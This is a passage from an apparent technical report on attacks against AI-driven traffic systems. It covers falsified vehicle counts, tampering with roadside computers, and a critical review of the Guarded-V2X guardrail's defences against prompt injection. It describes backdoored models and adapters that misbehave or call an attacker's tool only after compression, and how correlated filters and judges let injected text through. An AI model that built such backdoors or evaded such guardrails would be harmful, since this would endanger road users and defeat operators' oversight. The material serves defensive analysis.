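In a simulation of a real intersection in Cologne, the attack raised the average wait from 5.3 seconds to 15.4 seconds when the attacker could invent up to ten vehicles per lane, and to 27.2 seconds with up to twenty. Because the controller gave the attacker's approach more green time, the average wait there fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds with ten invented vehicles per lane, while on the other three approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. None of the signal's eight phases allowed conflicting movements, so the attack caused delays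 but not conflicting greens.

Even without the copy, the attacker could raise the average wait to 17.5 seconds under the first limit and 28.4 seconds under the second by reporting the longest permitted queue every time. An attacker with full access to the controller's internal calculations did hardly any better under the same restrictions. Hiding the software would therefore give little protection, so the agency has to limit or check the reports.

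How easily an attacker could falsify a vehicle count depends on how the intersection collects it. If one device reports the total for an approach, the attacker needs to compromise only that device. If the controller counts vehicles by their individually signed messages, the attacker needs several false identities, because each certificate counts as only one vehicle.

Saleh and colleagues tested a single intersection, and the controller they studied in detail was among the more vulnerable of those they trained. Across five controllers, ten fake vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. They did not test a language model, but LLMLight also uses lane counts, and nothing in its input would distinguish a false count from a true one. It might give the fake queue a green light, but none of these studies measured how often this would happen.

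### Testing reports against physical limits

Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether a queue grows faster than is physically possible, but they have not tested this. A simple version would use

*q*(*t* + Δ) = *q*(*t*) + *A* − *L*

where *q* is the number of vehicles in the queue, *A* is the number that arrive during the interval Δ, and *L* is the number that leave. Suppose a lane can deliver at most one vehicle every two seconds. Its queue can then grow by no more than five in ten seconds, and software could reject a report that ten vehicles had suddenly appeared. An attacker who added five in each of two intervals would pass.

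Counting departures can also help detect false queue reports. If vehicles report a queue of 20 but a loop at the stop line counts only three leaving during a long green, the queue may be false, or it may be real and stuck behind a stalled truck. The mismatch shows that there is a problem, but someone has to look at the camera to identify it.

Checks against physical limits are less useful for catching small changes. In the motorway study, the researchers kept every altered value within a plausible range. A car travelling at 90 km/h could appear to be doing 99, which is an ordinary speed. Comparing the reported speed with the car's position over time might expose the change, since a car doing 99 km/h travels 10 metres farther in four seconds than one doing 90. This works only if the position comes from a source the attacker has not altered.

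A language model can also make errors that checks on the incoming numbers would not reveal, such as deciding that a stopped car is moving. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Problems and challenges in LLM-based intelligent traffic motion prediction under cyberattacks*, propose converting the model's statements into quantities that software can test. For example, if the model predicts a lane change, the software would check that the car is moving sideways towards the lane boundary. They also warn that a gradual attack can escape a detector that looks for sudden anomalies. Their paper is a short commentary without experiments, so it gives no detection rates.

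### When one attacker influences several sources

Comparing sensors is a stronger check because an attacker who invents vehicles by radio does not put any metal over a loop in the road. Its value depends on how separate the sensors are. For a camera and a loop, the chance that an attacker deceives both is

P(camera deceived) × P(loop deceived, given that the camera is deceived)

If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each of two sensors and the attacks are unrelated, the chance of deceiving both is 1 per cent. That chance rises to 10 per cent if the same action always deceives both sensors, so the second sensor adds no protection.

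A person with a truck could take that second route. The driver parks on the loop, which registers a waiting vehicle. The truck's radio reports a breakdown, a panel on its side shows text to the camera, and the driver phones in a matching report. An operator would see four sources that agree, and a majority vote among them would support the attacker, although one person arranged them all. As with the resident's report, the truck is really there, and the operator has to check the recommended response separately.

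A second vision-language model using the same camera is not an independent source either. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) found that printed patterns designed to deceive one driving model often deceived others, especially models with related image-processing components. It concludes that using different model designs does not solve the problem by itself. Yang and colleagues suggest having neighbouring vehicles compare their predictions, but an attacker with several false identities could pose as some of those vehicles.

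The agency might reduce the risk from misleading signs by storing reference images of each intersection and having ordinary software flag any new text before the picture reaches the language model. It could then check temporary signs against its list of planned roadworks. None of the studies described here tested this method, and several ordinary events would complicate it. Emergency work may not be on the list, an operator may turn the camera, and snow or darkness can change the whole scene. Buses and trucks constantly bring new lettering into view. The software could cover all text on vehicles, but that would also hide the hazard plates on a tanker, which emergency crews need to know about after a crash. An attacker might replace the contents of an advertising board that is already in the reference image.

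### What to do after a failed check

After a check fails, the system still has to control traffic. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the missing or corrupted data from the remaining sensors and recent measurements, and pass the result to an ordinary signal controller. Neither the reconstruction model nor the controller is a language model. In simulations with sensor failures, average travel time was 12.75 per cent lower than with an earlier reconstruction method. The method also recovered much of the missing pattern in an hour of real roadside measurements after the researchers disabled six of the twelve detector channels.

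The researchers connected the system to roadside radars and a commercial signal controller for about nine hours, and it produced no recommendation outside the approved signal plan. The trial showed that the equipment can work together, but did not test the system against an attacker. The method relies on a separate detector to recognise bad data, and reconstructing the data does not always help. In one simulation of Jinan with strong random noise, the average travel time under a max-pressure controller rose from 321 seconds without reconstruction to 335 seconds with it.

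Switching to a fixed timing plan is simpler because it does not use the suspect data, but it can cause more delay than the attack. In the Cologne simulation, the average wait was 38.9 seconds with a fixed plan, compared with 27.2 seconds with the learned controller under the stronger attack. If a few suspicious reports were enough to trigger the fixed plan, an attacker could cause the longer delay by deliberately sending reports that look suspicious. An agency could reduce this risk by discarding only the suspect source's data and keeping the signals responsive to the other detectors.

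## What changes when the model runs at the roadside

The attackers described so far send reports, display signs or falsify measurements from outside the agency's computers. If an agency puts its model in a roadside cabinet, an attacker can also try to open the cabinet, copy the model or replace its software. Documented uses of language models at the roadside are still demonstrations and bench tests, so most of the evidence comes from other small AI computers and from street cameras.

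The table compares three places to run a model that describes camera footage. The entries are inferences about typical arrangements, and the repair times are rough estimates.

| Question | Cloud service | Regional edge server | Roadside cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can physically reach it? | The provider's data-centre staff | Agency staff and contractors in a locked building | Technicians, and anyone who forces the cabinet open |
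| What can an intruder steal? | Footage and records from every site, usually through a stolen account | The model, keys and footage for a district | The model, that computer's keys and recent footage from one site |
| What happens when the link fails? | Every site behind the failed link loses the model | Sites keep the model if only the internet link fails, but lose it if their link to the region fails | The model keeps running but cannot send alerts or receive updates |
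| How fast does a fix arrive? | Hours to days, because the provider installs it centrally | Days to weeks, for a few machines | Weeks to months, for hundreds of machines, some of which need a visit |
| How many sites share one flaw? | Every site that uses the service | Every site in the district, and other districts with the same software | One if the fault is local, all of them if every cabinet has the same model and software |

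### What an agency gains

*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) says that running AI close to the sensors allows quick decisions, improves privacy, saves bandwidth and lets a system work offline. *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Analytics on Edge–Cloud Fabrics for City-Scale Camera Networks* (Sharma, Naman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design of this kind for Bengaluru, India, which has more than 5,000 safety cameras. Some roadside units would have Nvidia Jetsons, which are compact computers with a graphics processor. Each Jetson would detect and track vehicles and send out short traffic summaries instead of raw video. The researchers tested the design with recorded footage and ordinary vehicle detectors, not language models.

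A local model can also keep working when the cloud link fails. If a cable fails just after a truck stalls at the intersection, a computer in the cabinet can still recognise the truck, and the roadside unit can still warn approaching vehicles. An alert to the traffic management centre would have to wait if it depended on the same cable. The benefit is therefore greatest for functions carried out entirely at the intersection.

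Local processing improves privacy only if outsiders cannot reach the cameras remotely. Oesch and colleagues cite the 2021 breach of Verkada, whose security cameras analysed video on the device. Hackers still accessed 150,000 live cameras because the company lacked basic protections such as strong passwords and proper network controls. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes how reporters watched a man on rollerblades in Georgia pass from one exposed camera feed to another.

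### Opening the cabinet

Oesch and colleagues classify attackers by their access to a device:

- With input access, an attacker can choose what the model sees and observe its normal output.
- With software control, the attacker runs an application or the operating system on the device.
- With device capture, the attacker holds the device and can read its storage or measure its electrical emissions.
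- With laboratory access, the attacker can also take the chips apart.

The main change at the roadside is that the device becomes much easier to capture, because its cabinet stands unattended on a public street. A person who holds a sign up to a traffic camera has input access.

Plate-reading cameras from the American company Flock Safety show that this threat is realistic. *Ben Jordan Exposes Severe Security Vulnerabilities in Flock Surveillance Cameras* (Privacy Guides, 2025) reports that anyone with physical access to one of these cameras could take full control of it and install software. The older firmware also stored its code unencrypted, a flaw that the Spanish vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-47824* (INCIBE, 2025) rates as low in severity. Flock Safety (2025) replied that an attacker would need physical access and intimate knowledge of the hardware, and said it would continue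 to fix the problems. The need for physical access rules out an attack from another country, but it protects a device on a roadside pole less than a server in a locked building, and attackers can learn about the hardware once someone publishes the details.

Jetsons have had comparable flaws. In September 2026, Kaiser's *Security Advisory* described how someone with physical access could bypass secure boot, the mechanism that lets only approved software start. The attack also revealed the disk encryption key. It affected several generations of Jetson, including the Orin family that the Bengaluru researchers used. NVD's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, and heise online's *AI platforms* describe earlier flaws that also required physical access. An agency should therefore expect more such flaws during the life of a cabinet.

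### Keys, footage and weights

An intruder who gets past the disk encryption can copy whatever the computer stores. Stolen credentials may do the most damage. With a roadside unit's signing key, the intruder can send messages that other devices accept as genuine. The agency can reduce this risk by keeping that key in the roadside unit rather than on the model's computer. A stolen password to central storage would be worse because it would expose footage from other sites.

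The amount of footage at risk depends largely on how long the computer keeps it. A thief who takes a computer that deletes video after 24 hours gets one-thirtieth as much as from one that keeps it for 30 days. But investigators may want the footage after a crash, so the agency could copy clips of crashes to a protected server and delete the rest early.

The model's weights, or parameters, may be the least secret item in the cabinet. Many small models are free to download, so an intruder who steals one learns little from the original weights. The intruder would learn more from the agency's own additions, which might include training on local traffic, standing instructions and guardrail rules.

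An attacker can also extract weights without reading the disk. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from image-recognition networks on two types of Jetson computer by measuring the electromagnetic signals the processors gave off. After days of preparation, each weight took five or six minutes to recover. At five minutes each, 13 billion weights would take one computer about 124,000 years. The work divides easily among many computers, but the method is still far more practical against a small network than a language model. Nvidia responded by advising customers to prevent physical access.

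The text that a model produces can leak more easily at the roadside. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed a probe against the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a language model with one billion parameters. They identified, with 97.2 per cent accuracy, which of 50 known words the model was writing. For words outside their training set, their top 100 candidates from a vocabulary of about 128,000 included the right word 67 per cent of the time. Such a leak could matter for a medical assistant, but someone close enough to attach the probe in a traffic cabinet could probably do more harm by tampering with the equipment.

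### Practising on a copy

An attacker who has copied the model can test attacks on their own computer, where the agency cannot see failed attempts, limit their number or block their source. An intruder who obtained a cabinet's disk would be in the same position as the attacker in the CHAI experiments, and would not need to take a sign onto the street until it had worked on the copy.

If every cabinet runs the same model, an attacker who has practised on one copy can use what they learned at other intersections. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with ordinary neural networks in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*. In a preliminary test, defences that gave a single device some protection failed once the attacker had a copy of the model and its defences. The only defence that still worked was retraining the model with different settings for each device, which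 is expensive.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer resources and alters the structure and weights of each copy while largely preserving its accuracy. It reduced the success of attacks carried from one copy to another by 49 per cent on average and by up to 81 per cent, but many attacks still worked. Oesch and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such variety protects a whole fleet, because attacks often transfer even between separately trained models. Variety would also multiply a road agency's testing, since an agency with 200 different models would have to check that each one recognises a stalled truck.

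Attackers can download a freely available model rather than steal it, so an agency that uses one should assume they have already practised on a similar model, wherever the agency runs it.

### Fitting the model into a small computer

A roadside computer has much less memory than a cloud server. The weights need approximately

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 13 billion parameters needs 26 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 6.5 GB at 4 bits. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) gives 8 to 16 GB as the usual memory of a Jetson-class module. The 16-bit version would not fit, and the 4-bit version would leave only 1.5 GB on the smallest of these modules for the operating system and the text and images in use.

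The formula gives a minimum. It predicts 3.8 GB for a model with 7.6 billion parameters at 4 bits, but *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) measured about 4.8 GB.

This reduction in bits, called quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values, which changes the model's behaviour slightly. Average accuracy may barely change while performance on a particular task or in poor conditions gets worse. *Recti-Q* (2026), a study of robot vision, found that compressed models could keep their accuracy on clean images but perform worse on unfamiliar ones.

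Other ways of saving resources can have uneven effects too. In *On-Demand Multi-Task Sparsity for Efficient Large-Model Deployment on Edge Devices*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used driving tasks to test methods that skip some of a model's layers. One existing method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on traffic lights from 69.7 to 98.2 per cent but lowered its accuracy on bicycles from 37.2 to 10.5 per cent. Their own method avoided this loss. A city that tested the existing method only on traffic lights would have concluded that it improved the model.

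Some software also discards the parts of an image that it rates as unimportant. According to *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026), an attacker can manipulate those ratings. At an intersection, the software might then discard the part of the image that shows a truck.

An agency may choose a smaller model instead of compressing a large one. Erol compared the 7.6-billion-parameter model with one of about 500 million parameters and found that they made different kinds of mistakes. When asked whether a visible object was absent, the small model wrongly said yes in every trial on one set of photographs, while the larger model did so in 14 per cent. An operator who asked such a model "Is the lane clear of trucks?" might get a false yes. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the two models also differ in design and numerical precision. The test used everyday photographs and ran on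 a desktop graphics card.

The effect of compression on resistance to hostile text is less clear. *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for compressed models, describes them as far more open to prompt injection than the originals. It adds that edge models often run without the server-side monitoring that could catch an attack. But a systematic study cited in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit compression largely preserved trustworthiness. The effect probably varies with the model and the compression method, so an agency cannot rely on test results for the uncompressed version.

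### Updates that turn hostile after compression

Compression also helps an attacker hide a tampered model. If the software rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, for example, 0.16 and 0.24 both become 0.2. Two models that behave differently before compression can therefore become identical after it. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that passes every test at full precision and misbehaves only after the customer compresses it.

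Dardini and colleagues demonstrated this with military translation models. In their tests, the full-precision models never confused friendly and hostile forces, but after compression one of them swapped the two in up to 85 per cent of cases. The messages were artificial, which may have made the attack easier. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had already achieved a similar effect on three language models using GGUF, a popular family of compressed formats.

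An attacker can supply just an adapter, a small file of extra weights that developers often add to fit a model to a task, instead of a whole model. Li and colleagues built a malicious adapter that behaved normally with a full-precision model but changed selected decisions when the same model ran in compressed form. In one test, the model called a tool of the attacker's choice instead of the correct one. The call was in a valid format, so a format check would not have rejected it. If a traffic assistant used such an adapter, a request to show a camera feed might close an incident record. None of these studies tested a traffic system, and each attack works only if the customer installs a file from a dishonest supplier.

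Li and colleagues recommend testing an adapter with both the full-precision and the compressed model, comparing the results with the correct answers, and repeating the test whenever the compression settings change. For an agency, this means testing the exact combination of model, adapter and settings that will run in the cabinet. The test can still miss an attack on a topic it does not cover.

### Slow repairs

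Kaiser's account of the Jetson flaw shows how long a repair can take before an agency receives it. His company reported the flaw to Nvidia on 20 May 2026 and published its advisory on 3 September, 106 days later. By then Nvidia had released fixes for all but one major branch of the software.

The agency then has to test the new version with its own model and cameras, choose a time when a failure would do little harm, and reach every site. Sending a 6.5 GB model over a 10 megabit-per-second link takes almost an hour and a half, even if nothing else uses the link. Some cabinets may be offline, and a computer that fails to restart needs a technician.

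An agency can update a few quiet intersections first and watch them for a week. That stops a bad update from disabling the whole network, but it leaves the other sites exposed for longer. If attackers are already using a flaw, the agency may have to accept the risk of a faster rollout or switch the models off until the fix is ready.

### One fault at many sites

Identical units are cheaper to buy and maintain, but they fail together. Suppose each of 100 intersections has a model that fails on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, about one site fails per day and staff can deal with it. If they have a common cause, such as the first snow of winter, nothing fails for 99 days and then all 100 sites fail at once. The average failure rate is the same, but 100 simultaneous failures could overwhelm the traffic management centre.

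A flaw in a cloud model can also affect every site that uses it, but the provider can correct it in one place. An agency that copies one model into every roadside cabinet still risks a shared failure and cannot repair it as quickly.

The models may also run on copies of the same software. NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026) records a Jetson flaw that could expose encrypted data, allow tampering and partly disrupt service across devices with the same machine ID. Roadside computers could end up with the same ID if an installer copied one disk to all of them without giving each its own.

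Some systems also combine what each site learns. In the Bengaluru design, every Jetson trains its vehicle detector on local images and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result to all the Jetsons. This keeps the training images local, but an attacker who controlled one Jetson might be able to pass tampered weights to the others through the shared model. This risk is inferred from the design, not from a reported attack.

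### Overloading the computer with false alarms

A roadside computer has a fixed capacity, while a cloud provider can usually add servers when demand rises. This matters for the system in *TAU-R1* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the closest published test to a working roadside language model. The test used 342 video clips from 28 roadside cameras in Carmel, Indiana. A 2-billion-parameter vision-language model classifies each clip as normal traffic or one of three kinds of anomaly. It passes anomalies to an 8-billion-parameter model, which summarizes what happened.

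The researchers timed the system with recorded clips on a Jetson AGX Orin with 64 GB of memory. The classifier took about 0.09 seconds per second of video and the summariser about 0.44. If costs add linearly, the load from *N* cameras is

load = *N* × (0.09 + 0.44 *f*)

where *f* is the share of video that the classifier flags as abnormal. A load of 1 uses the whole computer. For five cameras, the results are:

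| Share of video flagged | Calculation | Load |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 0.09 | 0.45 |
| A quarter | 5 × (0.09 + 0.11) | 1.00 |
| All | 5 × (0.09 + 0.44) | 2.65 |

On a quiet day, the computer is busy less than half the time. When the classifier flags everything, work arrives 2.65 times as fast as the computer can do it, so after ten minutes the computer has a backlog of 16.5 minutes. If a truck then stalls and the computer handles clips in order, it won't start summarizing the truck's clip until it has cleared that backlog.

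An attacker can therefore deny service by triggering false alarms, without breaking into the computer. Constant alarms at one of the five cameras would raise the load to only 0.89, but constant alarms at two would raise it to 1.33. TAU-R1 counts a vehicle stopped in an active lane as an anomaly, so an attacker might only need to park vehicles there. A large crash in view of several cameras could have the same effect without an attacker. Lin and colleagues trained the classifier to treat a missed anomaly as worse than a false alarm. This is reasonable for safety, but doubtful scenes then tend to go to the model that needs more computation.

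The calculation is only a guide, since the researchers did not report a test with five live cameras. Processing several clips together might reduce the load, while competition for memory might increase it. Sharma and colleagues measured their Jetsons' limits by adding video until the computers fell behind, and they note that heat can limit a sealed device's performance on a hot day. An agency could test TAU-R1 the same way, but it should make the classifier flag every clip, because normal traffic would not reveal the problem.

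Queue limits cap the delay. Suppose the software reserves enough capacity for the classifier to watch all five cameras and allows each camera only one clip waiting for a summary. A summary takes about 12.5 seconds when the model has the whole computer, or about 23 seconds with the remaining 55 per cent. At the slower rate, five waiting clips take just under two minutes. The limit for each camera also stops an attacker at one corner from filling the queue for the others.

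The queue limit makes the software discard some clips, possibly including one of a real crash. When there is no time for a summary, the software should still send the operator the classifier's short alert with a link to the video. It can also combine repeated alerts about the same stationary vehicle, so that a parked truck creates one job instead of a new one with every clip. An attacker could still flood the operator with alerts from several cameras, so the queue limit moves part of the overload from the computer to the control room.

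### From the model's computer to the signals

The model's computer may share a network with the signal controller, the roadside unit and the cameras. An intruder who takes over this computer can try to reach the other equipment in the cabinet from it. Network access was enough to command the signals in the Michigan field test, and it is enough to exploit some flaws in controller software. Even a model that has no tools and is only meant to describe traffic could therefore give an intruder a route to the lights.

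This path is an inference from separate findings. None of the studies described here demonstrates an attack that starts on a language model's computer and ends at a signal controller. But the individual steps are plausible, and putting a general-purpose computer in a cabinet adds software that may contain flaws. The conflict monitor would give its usual limited protection at the lights, but none against a false message from the roadside unit.

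An intruder could also reach the traffic management centre through a roadside cabinet, which needs a connection to the centre to send alerts and receive updates. If the centre trusts everything on that connection, forcing the lock on one cabinet at a remote intersection could expose the central system.

### Protections and their limits

Secure boot stops an intruder from starting the computer with altered software, but Kaiser's attack showed that a flaw in the approved software can defeat it. He still considers Nvidia's basic design sound and advises customers to install the fixes and replace default keys. Even perfect secure boot would not protect the model from hostile text or a misleading sign, because the approved software would be running as intended.

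Encrypted storage is most useful against someone who steals a disk or a switched-off computer. A running computer has to decrypt the model to use it, so an intruder who controls the software may be able to copy the decrypted model. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the operating system cannot read. Oesch and colleagues note that this area is usually small on edge devices, so most designs protect only part of a model. Researchers have also tried to make a stolen model file less useful, for example by encrypting weights, as in *LoREnc* (2026), or by locking the model to one device's key. Oesch and colleagues cite a case in which other researchers recovered information about such a key without reading it directly.

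Some hardware erases its keys when it detects tampering. This protects the data but gives a vandal an easy way to disable the computer. The agency has to decide whether an outage or the theft of the keys would be worse. If the computer only describes traffic, losing the service for a day may be preferable.

With signed updates, the computer installs only software signed by the agency or supplier. It should also refuse older signed versions, because an attacker could use one to bring back a flaw the agency had fixed. This makes it harder to recover from a bad update, because staff must re-sign the previous model as a new release before reinstalling it. A signature shows only who approved the file, so every cabinet will accept a supplier-approved model that contains a hidden fault. Oesch and colleagues advise that each field device have its own credentials and limited authority, and that none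 be able to sign updates for the others.

Network separation can keep a takeover of the model's computer from spreading. If the model only describes traffic, the agency can send it camera and detector data without giving it a path to the signal controller. If it also recommends signal timings, the agency has to let some messages through to the controller. A simple device between the model and the controller could accept only requests from a short list, such as a choice among approved timing plans, but an intruder could still send a permitted request at the wrong moment. Separation also fails if someone later connects the two networks for convenience, so technicians should check the wiring and settings during maintenance visits.

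These protections can fail without anyone noticing, so the agency needs evidence that each computer is still running the approved model. A device can report a measurement of its software to a central server, a process called attestation. Staff can also send it test images with known answers. But the measurement describes the software at only one moment, and a compromised computer might recognise the test images and answer them correctly. These checks are better at finding faulty or crudely altered machines than at detecting a careful intruder.

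When a check fails, a safe mode lets the intersection work without the model. The signal controller goes back to its ordinary detectors and timing plans, and operators watch the cameras themselves. The controller should make this change on its own when valid recommendations stop arriving, because a compromised computer cannot be trusted to switch itself off. But operators may notice the stalled truck later in safe mode, and an attacker may trigger safe mode deliberately, as with a switch to a fixed timing plan.

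When a cabinet loses its connection, the centre can neither check the model nor withdraw its permissions. Cancelling the cabinet's credentials stops future updates and access to central systems, but does not recover weights an intruder has already copied. Oesch and colleagues advise agencies to decide in advance what a disconnected device may keep doing. A road agency might, for example, let the device go on counting vehicles and storing footage, but have the signal controller ignore its recommendations after an hour without contact.

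## Filters and enforced limits on model output

Signed software and a locked cabinet protect a model from intruders, but not from hostile text in the messages it must read. An agency can use written instructions or training to steer the model toward safe behavior, try to detect and block hostile input, or limit what any output can cause, so that an attack does little harm even if it completely misleads the model.

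An assistant that reads motorists' reports and can post sign messages might receive a report containing commands. Its developer could tell it to ignore them, which works as long as the model follows that instruction. A detector could also reject reports that look like attacks, but only those it recognises. If the sign's own software accepts only a few approved warnings, the assistant cannot display anything else on the sign, whatever it has read.

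Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They say that instructions, training and detectors make an attack harder, but they expect guarantees only from designs that restrict what the model can do.

### The layers of Guarded-V2X

Guarded-V2X, the guardrail that Dewangan and Msahli designed for connected-vehicle networks, combines detection with limits on output. It covers advisory uses only and excludes physical attacks. Suppose an advisory reports a closed lane and also contains text meant to make an assistant hide another incident. The system handles it in five steps:

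1. A rule filter compares the text with fixed patterns, such as phrases common in injection attacks and characters that imitate other characters. It blocks the message or passes it on.
2. A classifier, a small model with 110 million parameters, gives the message a risk score between 0 and 1. The system blocks messages with high scores.
3. The main model, with 13 billion parameters, may consult only a signed collection of documents. Software checks each document's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, against an approved list.
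4. The main model has to answer by filling in a fixed form, which software checks before anything happens. The model can call only approved tools, and only a limited number of times in a given period.
5. Several judges, some of them rules and others language models, vote on the proposed action. They see the type of action, the risk score and the name of the tool, but never the original message.

Signing the collection stops an attacker from adding or altering a document. But as with a signed advisory, the signature also covers any hostile text that staff copied into a document, such as a resident's comment quoted in a planning report.

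Limiting the judges' input has a similar drawback. It keeps attackers' text from reaching them, so nobody can inject instructions that way. But if a resident's report had led the model to divert traffic past a school, the judges would receive only a sign message, a permitted tool and a score. Without the road's name, they could not distinguish this diversion from a sensible one.

### Threshold, delay and combined failure

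The classifier applies a simple rule to the score *s*(*x*) of a message *x*:

block if *s*(*x*) ≥ τ, pass if *s*(*x*) < τ

A lower threshold τ stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Dewangan and Msahli choose the threshold that minimises

*C*(τ) = *c*_fp P(*s* ≥ τ | harmless) + *c*_fn P(*s* < τ | hostile)

where *c*_fp is the cost of blocking a harmless message and *c*_fn the cost of missing an attack. They also require the classifier to block no more than 3 per cent of harmless messages, and settle on a threshold of 0.42.

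The layers run one after another, so their delays add up:

*T* = *T*_r + *T*_c + *T*_m + *T*_j

The time to process a message includes the time taken by the rule filter, the classifier, the main model and the judges. The target is for 95 per cent of messages to take no more than 150 milliseconds, and Dewangan and Msahli report 118 milliseconds.

That is surprisingly fast for a model of this size, which normally has to read all its weights from memory for every token it writes. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 6.5 GB. The model ran on a single 24 GB graphics card, and a fast card of that kind reads about 1 TB per second. At that speed, each token would take 6.5 milliseconds, so the model could write at most 18 tokens in 118 milliseconds, barely enough for a very short form.

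The last formula estimates the chance that an attack gets through every layer:

P(bypass) = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*_L

Here *P*ᵢ is the chance that an attack gets past layer *i*. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, the product is one in a thousand. As with a camera and a loop detector, this is the chance of getting past all three only if the layers fail independently. If all three miss the same attacks, such as those in an unfamiliar language, one attack in ten still succeeds.

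The design of Guarded-V2X gives reason to expect such correlation. The judges see the classifier's risk score, so an attack that deceives the classifier reaches them with a low score. Dewangan and Msahli acknowledge that the product is optimistic. They argue from their test results that joint failures are rare, but those results are hard to interpret.

### What the tests measured

All the main tests used simulated data. Dewangan and Msahli wrote templates based on roadside advisories, operator messages and maintenance notices, and used scripts to turn some of them into attacks. They used 16,000 messages to train the classifier, 2,000 to tune it and 2,000 for its final test, with equal numbers of harmless and hostile messages in each set. A separate test used 500 two-turn attacks.

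| Attack | Protection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, in one message | None | 100% |
| Direct, in one message | Written safety instructions | 96.2% |
| Direct, in one message | Rule filter and fixed form | 60.3% |
| Direct, in one message | Rule filter, classifier and fixed form | 57.2% |
| Over two turns | None | 0.6% (3 of 500) |
| Over two turns | Full system | 0% (0 of 500) |

Instructing the model to behave safely made little difference to the direct attacks. The partial version of Guarded-V2X still let more than half of them succeed, and results were similar for all eight main models tested.

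The table's figures of 57.2 per cent and zero are not directly comparable, because the attacks changed along with the protection, and the two-turn attacks rarely succeeded even on unprotected models. Dewangan and Msahli also warn against comparing the stages. For other attacks on the full system, they report only that fewer than 5 per cent succeeded in each category.

The two stages may also have measured different things. Without protection, direct attacks had a success rate of exactly 100 per cent on every model, including GPT-2, an early model not trained to follow instructions. One caption labels this measure an "allow rate", which suggests that it counted messages that nothing blocked. The two-turn test counted unsafe answers, and a model can receive a hostile message without giving an unsafe answer.

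Zero successes in 500 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none succeed is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.006.

That is also the rate for the unprotected models. If the protection had no effect, a difference at least as large as 3 successes in 500 against 0 in 500 would occur by chance about one time in four (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.25). The evaluation is therefore too small to show that Guarded-V2X helped against two-turn attacks.

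### Figures that conflict

Dewangan and Msahli also claim that Guarded-V2X reduced the success rate of two-turn attacks by 34.1 percentage points compared with GPT-4.5-Turbo, but a rate of 0.6 per cent cannot fall by more than 0.6 points. They describe this as a relative reduction of 98.6 per cent. Together, the two figures imply a fall from about 34.6 to 0.5 per cent, which does not match the 3 and 0 successes they report for this test.

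The comparison with rival products has the same problem. Attacks reportedly succeeded against three other guardrails 8.4 to 11.2 per cent of the time on the two-turn test, many times the rate for models with no guardrail. A filter that only blocks messages cannot make attacks more successful, so these figures probably come from a different test or counting method.

According to one passage, the rule filter and classifier together cut the success rate of direct attacks to 7.3 per cent, but the rate in the tables is 57.2 per cent for a system that contains both. The lower figure fits better with the classifier's own test results, in which it reportedly missed 2.0 per cent of attacks at a threshold of 0.42 and 6.9 per cent at 0.55. At the threshold of 0.5 used in this stage, it should have missed fewer than 7 per cent, unless the direct attacks were much harder to detect than those in that test.

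Another conflict concerns the area under the ROC curve. A ROC curve shows the share of attacks a classifier catches against the share of harmless messages it blocks, for every possible threshold. An area of 1 means that the classifier separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than guessing. At a threshold of 0.42, the classifier caught 98.0 per cent of attacks and blocked 2.7 per cent of harmless messages. Lowering the threshold can only catch more attacks, so the curve stays at or above 0.98 for the remaining 97.3 per cent of its width. The area must therefore be at least

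0.973 × 0.980 ≈ 0.95

but Dewangan and Msahli report 0.94.

Different data could explain only part of this conflict. Dewangan and Msahli chose the threshold on the tuning set and measured the area on the final test set, where the classifier may have done slightly worse. But the conflict also appears within a single set of 500 real roadside advisories, some of which they had altered to contain attacks. They report an area of 0.89 for this set, with 3.1 per cent of harmless messages blocked and 4.2 per cent of attacks missed, yet those error rates imply an area of at least 0.93. The figures would be compatible if the error rates described the whole guardrail and the area described only the classifier, but Dewangan and Msahli do not say this.

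The threshold results also contain an impossible pattern. The classifier reportedly missed 2.4 per cent of attacks at a threshold of 0.30, more than at 0.42. On the same data, the lower threshold cannot miss more attacks, because every message blocked at 0.42 is also blocked at 0.30.

The reported delays vary even more widely. Besides the 118 milliseconds for the guardrail, Dewangan and Msahli report 4.10 seconds for Guarded-V2X in the comparison of large central models, and about 5 milliseconds elsewhere. They explain that the longest delay is the time a central model takes to answer, which a roadside computer would not incur. An operator can usually wait four seconds for a summary, but an agency that relies on a central model should plan for that delay rather than 118 milliseconds.

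Guarded-V2X may still work, but its success rate is unknown, so the case for it has to rest on the reasoning behind its layers.

### When attacks are rare

Even if the classifier's error rates are right, they look much better in a test than they would in service. Half the test messages were attacks, whereas on a road network nearly all messages are harmless. The share of alarms that are real attacks is

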